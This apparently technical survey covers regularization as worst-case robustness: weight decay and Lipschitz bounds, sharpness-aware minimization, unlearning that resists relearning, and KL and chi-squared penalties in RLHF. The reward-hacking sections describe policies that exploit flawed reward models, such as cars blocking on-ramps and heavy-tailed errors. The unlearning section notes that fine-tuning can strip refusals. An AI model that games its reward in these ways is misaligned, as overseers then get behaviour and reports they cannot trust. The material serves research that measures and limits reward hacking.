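Weight decay penalizes the squared weights of every layer. Even in the smallest deep network, no adversary who changes the inputs does damage equal to this penalty for all weights. Let f(x) = uvx, with one weight u in the first layer and one weight v in the second. The weights (2, 2) and (4, 1) both give f(x) = 4x, so any change to the data does equal damage to both networks, but their penalties are 8 and 17.

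The penalized and worst-case problems could still have the same solution, because training can find the weights that represent each function with the lowest penalty. This is how gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network came to defend against an adversary limited in its Fourier coefficients. In a nonlinear network, however, the lowest penalty for a function need not reflect how much an attack raises the loss at the training points.

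Weight decay gives an upper bound on the network's sensitivity. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In ℓ2, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, or spectral norm. ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026).

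A layer's squared spectral norm is at most the sum of its squared weights. If the squared weights of ten layers add up to S, the product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore at most (S/10)⁵, because the product of nonnegative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. This bound is 1,024 for S = 40 and ten billion for S = 1,000.

A small bound would be valuable because it would make predictions easier to certify. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius ε if the predicted class leads every other class by more than √2 × ε × the bound. For a radius of 0.5, a lead of 7.1 is enough if the bound is 10, but a bound of ten billion would require an unrealistic lead of about 7.1 billion.

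The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far too large because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product is 100, but together the layers leave every input unchanged. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product does not account for useful properties of common activation functions, such as ReLU's slope never being negative.

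Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the difference on a small network with two inputs, where they could check a million points. The steepest slope they found was 144, while the product bound was 389. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the bound exceeded the steepest slope in a large sample of ImageNet images by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true Lipschitz constant lies between these two values and is generally infeasible to compute exactly. On a network smaller than ResNet50, testing blends of the images with the steepest slopes less than doubled the slopes found, so Khromov and Singh consider the lower value much closer to the network's sensitivity on realistic inputs.

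Directly limiting the spectral norms helps in small networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two CIFAR-10 networks that were both about 45 per cent accurate without an attack. The one with a Lipschitz bound of 15 stayed more accurate under larger ℓ2 attacks than the one with a bound of 7,619. The two also used different optimizers, so the bound may not explain the whole difference.

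The approach is much harder to apply to language models. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 39 per cent for an unconstrained model. Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match the unconstrained model. The largest activation on one batch of text was still only 160 in this model, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one, so the constraint clearly had an effect. But a bound of 10²⁶⁴ does not exclude any realistic attack.

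### Normalization layers

Weight decay may not limit the function at all if the network has normalization layers. Batch normalization subtracts the average of a unit's values over a batch of examples and divides the result by their standard deviation. Dividing all the weights into a unit by ten also divides its values and their standard deviation by ten, so the normalized output stays the same. For example, weights of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) give the same function, but their squared lengths are 25 and 0.25.

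van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concludes that the penalty has no regularizing effect on such weights. It can become as small as we like without changing the function, so its strength does not affect which function is best. The product of the raw spectral norms also shrinks with the weights, although the network's sensitivity stays the same. A valid Lipschitz bound therefore has to include the division by the standard deviation.

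Weight decay still affects training, because a step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. For plain gradient descent, the effective step size is η/‖w‖₂², where η is the nominal step size. Gradient steps lengthen the vector and decay shortens it. In van Laarhoven's model, these effects balance at a length proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), so the effective step size is proportional to √(ηλ) and increases with stronger weight decay. (The paper prints √(η/λ), but √(ηλ) follows from its own formulas.)

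van Laarhoven confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers. Test error stayed roughly constant when η and λ changed in ways that kept the effective step size the same. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the strength of the penalty hardly mattered, except at very large values. Weight decay can therefore improve accuracy through the course of training without corresponding to any adversary.

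### An adversary who changes the weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the data alone and lets the adversary change the weights. Its objective is to choose w so as to minimize

the largest loss at w + v, over all weight changes v of length at most ρ

Finding the worst v exactly would be expensive, so each update takes two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at w and move a distance ρ in that direction, where the loss rises fastest.
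2. Compute the gradient at this new point, return to w, and take an ordinary training step from there with the second gradient.

To first order, SAM adds ρ times the ℓ2 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights. This gradient is zero at a minimum, where the largest rise in loss within distance ρ is about ½ρ² times the largest curvature. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. With ρ = 0.1, the worst losses within that distance are 0.5 and 0.015, so SAM's objective is lower at the second, flatter minimum.

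Normalization layers also make ρ harder to interpret, because the weights can shrink without changing the function. If they shrink to a tenth of their size, a perturbation of length ρ becomes ten times as large relative to them. Weight decay can therefore strengthen SAM's adversary. An adaptive variant of SAM addresses this by scaling the perturbation to the size of the weights.

### Weight and input perturbations in a linear model

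In a linear model, changing the weights by v changes the score by v·x, so an adversary who can change the weights by up to ρ in ℓ2 norm can move the score by up to ρ‖x‖₂. An adversary who can change the input by up to ε can move it by up to ε‖w‖₂. At the point (2, 1), the earlier ℓ2 separator, with weights (0.4, 0.2), has a safe radius of 2.24 for input changes and 0.45 for weight changes. Doubling the weights raises the weight radius to 0.89 but leaves the input radius at 2.24. Larger weights can therefore make a classifier more robust to a weight adversary of fixed size without moving its decision boundary.

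The difference disappears if the limits are relative. Changing either the weight vector or the input by 10 per cent of its length can move the score by up to 0.1 × ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂.

In linear least squares, the weight adversary has no effect on the solution. The squared error has the same curvature at all weights. An adversary who moves the weights by ρ along the direction of greatest curvature, choosing the sign that raises the error more, therefore always adds at least ρ² times a constant that depends only on the inputs. At the ordinary least-squares solution, the adversary can add no more than this amount, so that solution minimizes SAM's objective for every ρ. An input adversary, by contrast, leads to ridge regression.

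### SAM against input attacks

In deep networks, sensitivity to weight changes is related to sensitivity to input changes. Newhouse and colleagues point out that changing an early layer's weights changes the input to later layers, so the effect depends on how sensitive those layers are to their inputs. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar argument to explain why SAM might also protect against input attacks. The argument is informal. A weight change can move a layer's output in any direction, while an input change can move it only in directions that the weights allow.

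They also analyze a linear classifier with one reliable feature, which small attacks cannot reverse, and many weak features, which small attacks can reverse. Both SAM and adversarial training increase the relative weight of the reliable feature. If the weak features have an average strength of 0.1, adversarial training with a radius of 0.05 doubles that relative weight. SAM with the same radius raises it by less than 0.2 per cent, because SAM's effect grows only with the square of the radius.

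The experiments all show that SAM gives some protection, though much less than adversarial training. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.125. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches.

| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
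| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 radius 0.06 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM when ordinary accuracy has priority, because it improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack relative to SGD. Their headline comparison, against adversarial training with a larger radius, makes the case for SAM look stronger than their full results do. With a radius of 0.06, adversarial training has ordinary accuracy 3.5 points lower than SAM at ρ = 0.5, but nearly double the accuracy under attack.

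SAM can also be the optimizer in adversarial training. Yan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. At the end of training, a large convolutional network had 46.2 per cent accuracy under attack with SAM and 37.2 per cent with SGD. When they kept the best version of the network from any point in training, the figures were 46.1 and 44.1 per cent. Most of SAM's advantage therefore came from preventing a late loss of robustness, which stopping early also limits. For a vision transformer, SAM was ahead at the end of training, but SGD's best version was more accurate under attack than SAM's, at 31.0 per cent against 28.1.

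### Rounding, hardware noise and fine-tuning

Some real disturbances do change the weights. Quantization rounds them to fewer digits to save memory, and analog hardware stores them with small random errors. Newhouse and colleagues list quantization as one use for a bound on a network's sensitivity to its weights.

Rounding errors can move a network's weights farther than SAM's adversary does but change the loss much less, because they aren't chosen to increase it. Suppose a network has 11 million weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and quantization rounds each to one of 256 evenly spaced values. The typical rounding error is 0.0011 per weight, so the vector of all the errors has a length of about 3.8, compared with SAM's radius of 0.4. If the errors are unrelated to the gradient, they typically change the loss by only 0.0011 times the gradient's length, to first order. The adversary at radius 0.4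 changes it by 0.4 times that length, about 350 times as much. A network can therefore tolerate quantization without being robust to the worst weight change of the same length. Hardware errors that affect many weights in the same way may be more harmful than independent ones.

Fine-tuning is closer to a deliberate attack, because it moves the weights toward a new goal. It can also move them far beyond SAM's radius. With Adam, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and 100 steps, each weight can move by about 0.001, so the total change in a model with seven billion weights could have a length of up to 84. Only part of that change would undo the earlier training, but SAM's objective gives no guarantee for weights that far away.

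### Unlearning in language models

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as dangerous technical information. In a relearning attack, someone tries to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of the removed material. SAM suits this threat better than it suits input attacks, because fine-tuning and SAM's adversary both change the weights. When SAM is applied to the unlearning loss, its adversary shifts the weights to the nearby point where the knowledge returns most strongly, and training then suppresses the knowledge there too.

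*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that SAM made unlearning significantly more robust to relearning, and was particularly effective among several methods that smooth the loss. It also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. This fits the link between weight and input sensitivity, although SAM's objective does not contain a prompt adversary. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to remove hallucinations from models that handle both images and text, in a way designed to survive relearning.

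SAM's protection should depend on how far the attacker moves the weights and in which direction. An attacker with more data, more steps or a larger step size can leave the region that SAM covers, so resistance to brief fine-tuning is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

Both papers are about unlearning, so they don't show whether SAM also makes safety training harder to undo. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Fine-tuning then only has to remove the refusals, which may take a smaller change to the weights than restoring lost knowledge.

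## Entropy and KL penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action can be a whole response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then trains the language model to score highly on it. To keep the language model from changing too much, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a single prompt, training maximizes

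average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence here is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π. The strength of the penalty is 1/β, so a small β means a strong penalty. (Many papers write β for the strength itself.)

### An adversary who changes the rewards

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses convex duality to derive the adversary implied by the penalty. The adversary subtracts an amount Δr, which may be negative, from the reward of each response. It may choose any amounts for which the average of exp(βΔr) under the reference policy is at most 1.

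A short proof shows that the match is exact. For any policy, β times the average of Δr, minus the KL divergence, equals the average under π of

log(π₀ exp(βΔr)/π)

The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most the logarithm of the reference policy's average of exp(βΔr), which is at most log 1 = 0. The adversary can therefore lower the average reward by at most (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀). It reaches this limit with

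Δr = (1/β) log(π/π₀)

This choice is allowed because the average of π/π₀ under the reference policy is 1.

Suppose there are two responses, β = 1, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the new policy is (0.9, 0.1). The worst Δr is (log 1.8, log 0.2) = (0.588, −1.609), so the adversary lowers the reward of the response that the new policy favors and raises the other's. The average reward falls by 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368, which is the KL penalty.

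If the original rewards are 2.197 and 0, then (0.9, 0.1) is the best policy for the penalized objective, and the adversary's changes bring both rewards to 1.609. Shifting probability from one response to the other then doesn't change the expected modified reward. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the modified rewards are equal in general for the best policy under a KL penalty, but not for other policies.

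The adversary can lower the reward for a single response by at most (1/β) log(1/π₀), where π₀ is the response's reference probability. This equals the penalty on a policy that always gives that response. With β = 1, the limit is 0.69 for a response with a reference probability of one half, and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. The limit rises by only 2.3 for a response that is ten times rarer.

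In tasks with many steps, the limit on the adversary applies separately in each state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained a policy on a small grid with a reward of 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water. In states next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the rewards for moving towards the water. With a weak penalty, the policy barely differed from an unregularized one.

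### Entropy and chi-squared penalties

Instead of a KL penalty, many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which is the average of −log π and measures how random the policy is. With K possible actions, the KL divergence from a uniform reference policy is log K minus the entropy. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with this reference therefore have the same best policy, but their adversaries' changes to the rewards differ by a constant. The table shows the worst changes to the rewards in the example, with β = 1.

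| Regularizer | First reward | Second reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | −0.588 | +1.609 | −0.368 |
| Entropy bonus | +0.105 | +2.303 | +0.325 |
| Half the chi-squared divergence | −0.480 | +1.120 | −0.320 |

The adversary for the entropy bonus can only make reward changes for which the sum of exp(βΔr) is at most 1. Leaving all the rewards alone gives a sum of K, so this adversary has to raise some of them, and its worst choice never lowers any. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) used this set of changes and concluded that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this conclusion no longer holds once the constraint includes the uniform reference policy. The two adversaries differ by a constant, (log K)/β, which grows with the penalty's strength.

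KL belongs to the family of alpha-divergences, which also includes half the chi-squared divergence. For a chi-squared penalty, one matching perturbation set contains every Δr for which

average of Δr + (β/2) × variance of Δr ≤ 0

where both quantities are taken under the reference policy. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as for chi-squared balls over data. This adversary can take up to (1/π₀ − 1)/(2β) from a single response. For the one-in-a-million response with β = 1, that is about 500,000, compared with 13.8 under the KL penalty.

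### Changed dynamics

The dynamics of a task determine which state follows each action. A robot trained on a dry floor may slip on a wet one even though the reward for reaching its destination is the same. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that a penalty on the policy corresponds to uncertain rewards, while uncertain dynamics add a term that depends on the value function, which is the expected future reward from each state.

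Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. An adversary who can shift 0.1 of the probability to the worse state lowers the expected value from 9 to 8. If the better state is worth 100, the same shift lowers it from 90 to 80. A KL penalty on the policy is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the values of the next states. These values play the role of the weights in a linear model. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the work and proves an exact equivalence by regularizing both the policy and the values.

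Derman and colleagues match the KL penalty to a different set of reward perturbations, in which each action's reward has its own lower limit. Brekelmans and colleagues' set is larger, but the worst case is the same.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that entropy regularization can also protect against some changes in dynamics. They treat such a change as a change in reward that depends on the next state, and derive a lower bound on performance. The bound applies when the agent is trained on the logarithm of the reward plus an entropy term that covers both the action and the next state. Adding an entropy bonus to the original reward does not give the same guarantee for that reward.

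*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards, some single reward makes entropy-regularized training return the policy that is robust to that set. However, the proof sets this reward to the logarithm of the robust policy, so finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on a flawed reward without behaving as intended. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator, where a few automated cars receive a reward for the average speed of all traffic. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving fast but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

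*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the true value of a response as the learned reward plus an error. Let Δr be the amount by which the learned reward is too high. A KL penalty covers the errors in the adversary's set, which are those for which the reference policy's average of exp(βΔr) is at most 1. For these errors, the average true reward is at least as high as the penalized objective. If the average of exp(βΔr) is some number A greater than 1, this lower bound falls by (1/β) log A.

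Suppose a worthless response has a reference probability of one in a million, all other responses have a reward of 0, and β = 1. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(βr), where r is the learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model gives the worthless response a reward of 10, the policy produces it 2.2 per cent of the time; if the reward is 20, it does so 99.8 per cent of the time. An error of 20 exceeds 13.8, the most that the KL adversary can subtract from this response's reward. Doubling the penalty's strength, which halves β, raises that limit to 27.6, and the policy again produces the response 2.2 per cent of the time.

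*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and two other methods that learn directly from preferences. It found consistent over-optimization at several KL budgets in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

### Heavy-tailed errors

No KL penalty, however strong, defends against an error Δr with a heavy right tail, meaning that the chance of Δr exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For such an error, the average of exp(βΔr) is infinite for every positive β, so the error lies outside the adversary's set even after we subtract a constant from it.

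Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. The proof constructs a policy that assigns a total probability of about c/t to responses with rewards above t, where c is a constant. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more, however large t is.

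The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10. The reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference can barely increase the true reward, so almost all its gain in learned reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Training may not end at such a policy, since other policies also achieve high rewards. But Kwa and colleagues think the outcome is likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target, because more extreme hacking can then raise the reward without increasing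 the divergence.

They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. The factor exp(βr) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so under independence the true reward rises as much as it would without any error. The error's tails must be thinner than any exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once the penalty is weak enough. For example, if the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the average of the error's factor is finite only when the penalty's strength exceeds 1.

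Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

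A light tail is not enough to prevent hacking either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that true reward eventually falls as optimization continues. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true reward, which violates the independence condition. Capping the learned reward would remove a heavy tail but can introduce a new error. In a stock-trading system, for example, a cap would remove the incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

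### The case for chi-squared penalties

A reward model usually learns from responses that the reference policy produced. Its errors may therefore be small on average under that policy and still be large on responses that the policy rarely gives. If the root mean square error under the reference policy is e, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average absolute error under a new policy to

e × √(1 + χ²)

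where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. With e = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 when χ² is 3, and 1 when χ² is 99. A small KL divergence gives no comparable protection. The heavy-tailed policy in the table with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method, χPO, on this bound. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). Its objective combines KL and chi-squared penalties, because a chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, where the derivation of DPO fails. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty lets a response become up to about exp(βR) times as likely as under the reference policy. The mixed penalty limits this factor to about 1 + βR, up to a constant. With βR = 5, these expressions equal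 about 148 and 6.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy the training data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it could choose. Their bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so it gives little indication of how much data is needed in practice. They note that it is unclear how to choose the best penalty strength from the data. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the method to private and corrupted preference labels.

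The stronger penalty can also suppress good responses. In the example with a learned reward of 20, a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence at β = 1 limits the worthless response to a probability of 21 in a million, compared with 99.8 per cent under KL. It would suppress an excellent response just as much if the reference policy produced it equally rarely, because the penalty contains no information about which rewards are wrong.

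### Correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the reward error by its correlation c with the true reward under the reference policy. They apply the penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Small changes in action can add up over many steps, as when slightly lower insulin doses push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. If both improvements are in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

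true improvement ≥ (learned improvement − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c

The result applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy can reach. With c = 0.8, a learned improvement of 1.5 and χ² = 4, it guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. If χ² rises to 9, the bound falls to −0.375, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

The penalties were tested in five environments, and the table gives the true reward in three of them. Each value is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength. The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

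| Training | Traffic | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as on actions |

In glucose control, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy matters far more than switching from KL to chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, and chi-squared's advantage over KL is 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with KL.

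Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reply that the earlier guarantee is weak. They find the exact worst case over all rewards with correlation c:

c × learned improvement − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − (learned improvement)²)

The formula gives 0.41 and −0.36 for the two cases above. It also shows that, for a single prompt, a policy is sure to help if it changes each response's probability in proportion to that response's normalized learned reward. The second term is then zero, and the true reward rises by c times the learned improvement.

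Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' in the same five environments, with five runs each, and reported better worst-case rewards. That measure favors their method, which optimizes it directly. In a broader test on traffic and pandemic control, they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, and their method had a higher average and lower variance over much of the range. Part of the benefit comes from better estimates of how far the policy has moved, since training the estimator for longer also improved the older method. Users still have to guess the correlation, and the values Liu and colleagues selected ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control.

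### Experiments with heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, test Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average learned reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

In their first experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model for up to 1,500 steps, and used a stronger reward model to score its responses to 128 held-out prompts. To make the rewards heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the score typically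 rose and leveled off.

Every penalty had a strength of 1, which favors the Rényi penalties because a Rényi divergence never gets smaller as its order rises. Raising rewards to a power also makes the penalty weaker relative to the rewards, since a reward of 2 becomes 256 at the power 8. Some of the collapse may therefore come from a KL penalty that was too weak. Tuning each penalty's strength separately would make the comparison more informative.

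In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the rewards untransformed and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts to find token sequences that exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With a KL penalty, a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell, but it leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. This is better evidence that hacking can produce heavy tails by itself, although the reward model received only the response tokens, not the prompt.

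Best-of-n sampling also limits heavy-tailed errors. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. No response becomes more than n times as likely, so the average size of the error grows at most n-fold.

### Penalties that use other information

A KL penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy, and reward models can be wrong about common responses too. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, instead start from a distribution of possible rewards for each response, which can come from several reward models. An adversary who reweights these rewards at a KL cost turns them into one cautious reward,

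−(1/β) log(average of exp(−β × reward))

If four models give a response 5 and a fifth gives it 0, the ordinary average is 4. The cautious reward is 1.58 at β = 1 and 3.78 at β = 0.1. It approaches the lowest score as β grows and the average as β shrinks. In this formula, a stronger KL penalty therefore means less caution about disagreement between the models. For small β, the formula is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance, a rule developers already use to combine reward models. The method depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong, so it misses errors they all share. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, using several reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

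*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual KL penalty on each token reduces reward hacking but restricts the policy too much. Its method instead penalizes responses that are unusual in the reward model's internal representation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces distance from the reference policy as the main safeguard with a penalty that favors flat regions of the objective, where it finds that the reward model is more accurate. The paper reports better results than with a KL penalty in RLHF, in mathematics tasks with rule-based rewards and in tasks judged by another language model. Its penalty resembles sharpness-aware minimization, whose adversary changes the model's weights rather than the rewards, so its protection against wrong rewards depends on the reward model being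 more accurate in flat regions.

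## Attacks that match the penalty and attacks that do not

A linear model that resists attacks in one norm can be very sensitive to attacks in another. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, so its weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 100. Changing every feature by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 1. This change has an ℓ2 norm of 1, and no other change with that ℓ2 norm moves the score further, but its ℓ∞ norm is only 0.01. A classifier with one weight of 1 and 9,999 zeros also has weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an ℓ2 penalty is the same for both classifiers. To move the second classifier's score by 1, however, an attacker has to change the only feature it uses by 1, which is 100 times as large a change in ℓ∞.

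The ℓ1 norm of p weights is at most √p times their ℓ2 norm. Ribeiro and colleagues apply this fact to the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which is the model that ℓ2 adversarial training returns below its threshold radius. They prove that an ℓ∞ attack of size ε on new data raises the model's root mean squared error by at most ε√p‖w‖₂, and they attribute these models' vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks to the factor √p. An upper bound alone can't show this, but their proof also shows that the attack raises the mean squared error by at least ε²‖w‖₁². If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√p‖w‖₂, so the damage is close to the worst case, but it is much smaller if a few weights dominate.

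### Choosing a penalty for adversarial training

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) study which penalty works best when training already includes the attack. The inputs have d independent, normally distributed features, and a hidden linear rule determines the labels. They fit a linear classifier to n examples by minimizing the adversarial logistic loss plus λ times the sum of |wⱼ|ʳ over the classifier's weights wⱼ. The penalty is ℓ1 when r = 1 and ridge when r = 2. They derive exact formulas for the error on new data in the limit where n and d grow with n/d fixed.

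The error under attack has two parts. The standard error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If the labels contain no noise, it depends only on the angle between the learned and true weights. An angle of 45 degrees, for example, gives an error of 25 per cent. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε flips a correct prediction if the score is within ε‖w‖₁ of zero. The scores have a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, so the boundary error depends on ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

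This ratio can be large even for a classifier that has learned the true rule. If the rule gives equal weight to 10,000 features, an attack that changes each feature by 0.01 flips 68 per cent of the predictions. If it gives equal weight to 100 of those features and zero to the rest, the same attack flips 8 per cent.

Vilucchio and colleagues compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties, each tuned to its best strength, under an ℓ∞ attack. When the ratio of training examples to features (n/d) was small, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest error under attack. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which approached zero as n/d shrank only with this penalty. They inferred this behavior from numerical solutions of their equations and did not prove it.

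A likely reason is that an ℓ1 penalty usually leaves no more nonzero weights than there are training examples. With 10 examples and 1,000 features, this limits ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ to at most 3.2, while it can reach 31.6 if all the weights are nonzero. But the standard error approaches 50 per cent as n/d shrinks, so in this extreme case the ℓ1 penalty provides only a small benefit, which is that an attack can't make the classifier worse than guessing.

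When there was more data, with as many examples as features, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the ℓ∞ attack grew stronger. Without an attack, ridge suits the many small weights of the true rule. A stronger attack makes the boundary error more important, which favors a small ℓ1 norm. For attacks of moderate strength, the best r was between 1 and 2, so the dual norm, ℓ1, was not the best penalty even in this simple setting. Under attacks limited in the ℓ3/2 norm, whose dual is the ℓ3 norm, the best r moved towards 3.

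They also tested an attacker who finds half of the features harder to change. The limit on this attacker's changes counts squared changes to the harder half 2.5 times as heavily. The dual norm does the reverse, penalizing the model's squared weights on the easier half 2.5 times as heavily. This penalty gave a lower error under attack than ordinary ridge, and its advantage grew as the attack got stronger. Developers who know which features an attacker can easily change can therefore use that knowledge in a weighted form of ridge.

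### Linear classifiers trained without attacks

The penalty can also replace adversarial training. Faghri and colleagues trained linear classifiers on separable synthetic data, then increased the size of the attack until a training point changed class. Against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, classifiers trained with either the matching penalty or the matching optimizer reached the largest possible safe radius. The penalty achieved this once it was weak enough, as the theory predicts.

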